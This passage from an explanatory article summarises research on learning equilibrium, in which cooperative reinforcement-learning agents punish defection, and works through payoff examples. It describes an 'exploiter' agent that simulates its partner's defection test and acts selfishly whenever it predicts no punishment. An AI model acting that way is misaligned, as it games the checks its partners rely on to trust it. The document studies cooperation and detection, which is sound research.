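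Waiting to learn more before committing would reduce mistakes, but a player that waits alone may find that the other has already committed. For waiting to work, both players need a way to verify that neither has committed.

### Making the learning algorithm the strategy

So far, each agent's learning algorithm has been a given, but owners choose these algorithms too. Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced "learning equilibrium" in the early 2000s for the case where the choice of algorithm is itself the strategy. In the 2020 working draft *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché distinguish two games. The agents play the "base game", such as the one between Row and Column. Their owners play the "learning game", in which each submits a learning algorithm and gets its agent's long-run average payoff. A learning equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium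 of the learning game, so no owner can gain by submitting a different algorithm.

Two learners can reach a Nash equilibrium of the base game without being in learning equilibrium. If Row and Column both learn from single acts, they settle at Up/Right, but Column's owner could have done better by submitting a program that always plays Left.

Clifton and Riché construct algorithms that cooperate and also punish departures from cooperation. They measure cooperation with a welfare function, which combines the owners' payoffs into a single score. The simplest one adds them up. Play proceeds in blocks:

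1. If the other agent cooperated throughout the last block, the algorithm spends the first part of the new block learning the policies that maximise welfare, then plays its part in them.
2. If the other agent departed from the cooperative algorithm at any time in the last block, the algorithm spends the first part of the new block learning how to hold that agent's payoff down, then does so.

After one block of punishment, the algorithm gives the other agent another chance. So the two agents can learn to cooperate in an environment that neither knew beforehand, and an owner that submits a purely selfish learner faces punishment.

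In the running example, suppose the cooperative outcome is Down/Left, which gives each player 5 a round. If Column reverts to Right for a block, it gets 6 a round, but Row's algorithm plays Up in the next block and Column gets 1. With blocks of equal length, Column averages 3.5 by alternating. If Row departs from the agreement instead, Column can hold Row to about 4.29 by playing Right five-sevenths of the time. Either punishment therefore leaves the player who departed with less than it gets by cooperating.

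Clifton and Riché prove that their algorithms form a learning equilibrium under several assumptions. Each agent must be able to check whether the other's behaviour matches the cooperative algorithm, and punishment must leave an agent worse off than cooperation would. Agents must be able to learn both cooperative and punishing policies fast enough, and the time they spend learning them must become a negligible share of play. The environment must also let agents recover from any mistake. Clifton and Riché consider this assumption unrealistic and perhaps the most important obstacle to using the theory.

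The theorem also uses long-run averages, so temporary gains don't count. If an owner discounts the future, the punishment has to come soon enough to outweigh the gain. With a discount factor of 0.99, Column would gain by alternating if each block lasted 138 rounds or more.

### Detecting a learner that does not cooperate

In practice, an agent may see the other's actions but not the policy behind them. Clifton and Riché's experimental algorithm, "learning tit-for-tat", therefore runs a statistical test on the other agent's recent actions. The test compares the hypothesis that the agent is following a cooperative learning algorithm with one that allows any policy. If the second fits the actions clearly better, learning tit-for-tat punishes the other agent.

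Two such agents learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game, where agents move around a grid and collect coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Against an ordinary selfish learner, learning tit-for-tat punished successfully but greatly reduced its own payoff.

The test needed a lot of tuning. In the Coin Game, an agent can often reach a coin by several equally short paths, and an agent that took an unexpected path could look like a defector. Clifton and Riché reduced these false alarms by changing the training to make the policies more random.

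A later version, *Towards cooperation in learning games*, adds an "exploiter", an opponent that simulates the test and acts selfishly whenever it predicts that it will go unpunished. Clifton and Riché treat the test's strictness as a strategic choice. A lenient agent punishes only if at least 95% of resampled comparisons point to defection, while a suspicious one requires only 55%. The payoffs below are averages over 4,000 steps of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection gives each −2.

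| First agent | Second agent | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Lenient | −1.11, −1.11 |
| Suspicious | Suspicious | −1.28, −1.20 |
| Lenient | Exploiter that expects a lenient test | −1.41, −0.98 |
| Suspicious | Exploiter that expects a lenient test | −0.91, −1.81 |

A suspicious agent deters the exploiter but loses more to false alarms when paired with another suspicious agent. In equilibrium, when the owners can choose from the full set of agents, the first owner submits a lenient agent 88% of the time and a suspicious one otherwise. The second owner submits a suspicious cooperative agent 88% of the time and the exploiter otherwise. The owners average −1.23 and −1.08 respectively, so the exploiter benefits its owner in the short run. By the end of training, however, every pairing had converged to mutual cooperation, including those with exploiters.

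### What the owners must agree on

The construction requires owners to use the same welfare function, or at least functions that recommend the same behaviour. In the running example, adding up the payoffs does not decide between Down/Left and Down/Right, because both total 10. Column's owner prefers Down/Right, where it gets 6, but Row would get only 4 there, and no punishment could make Row accept that because it can secure about 4.29 by itself. A rule that favours equal payoffs would select Down/Left. If Row's algorithm aimed for Down/Left and Column's aimed for a mixture with more of Right, Row's algorithm would treat Column as a defector, and the resulting punishment would hurt both.

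Clifton and Riché let the owners choose the welfare function and suggest that they agree on one before deployment. They also assume that the agents know each other's rewards. Without this assumption, an owner could misstate its payoffs to move the welfare-maximising outcome in its favour, much as owners gain by misreporting to their own agents. Clifton and Riché mention incentives for truthful reporting and uncertainty about rewards as subjects for further work.

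Some recent research tries to do without a shared standard. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), an agent learns only from its own reward and models its opponent to try to resist exploitation and lead a defecting partner to cooperate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar aim for language models, which should stop cooperating once they have evidence that the other agent is uncooperative.

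The owners also have to agree before either acts alone. Otherwise, the race to commit could move from the agents to their owners. For example, Row's owner could publicly deploy a program that always plays Up and never learns. Column's owner would then do best to submit a program that plays Right, since punishing Row would not change how Row's program plays.
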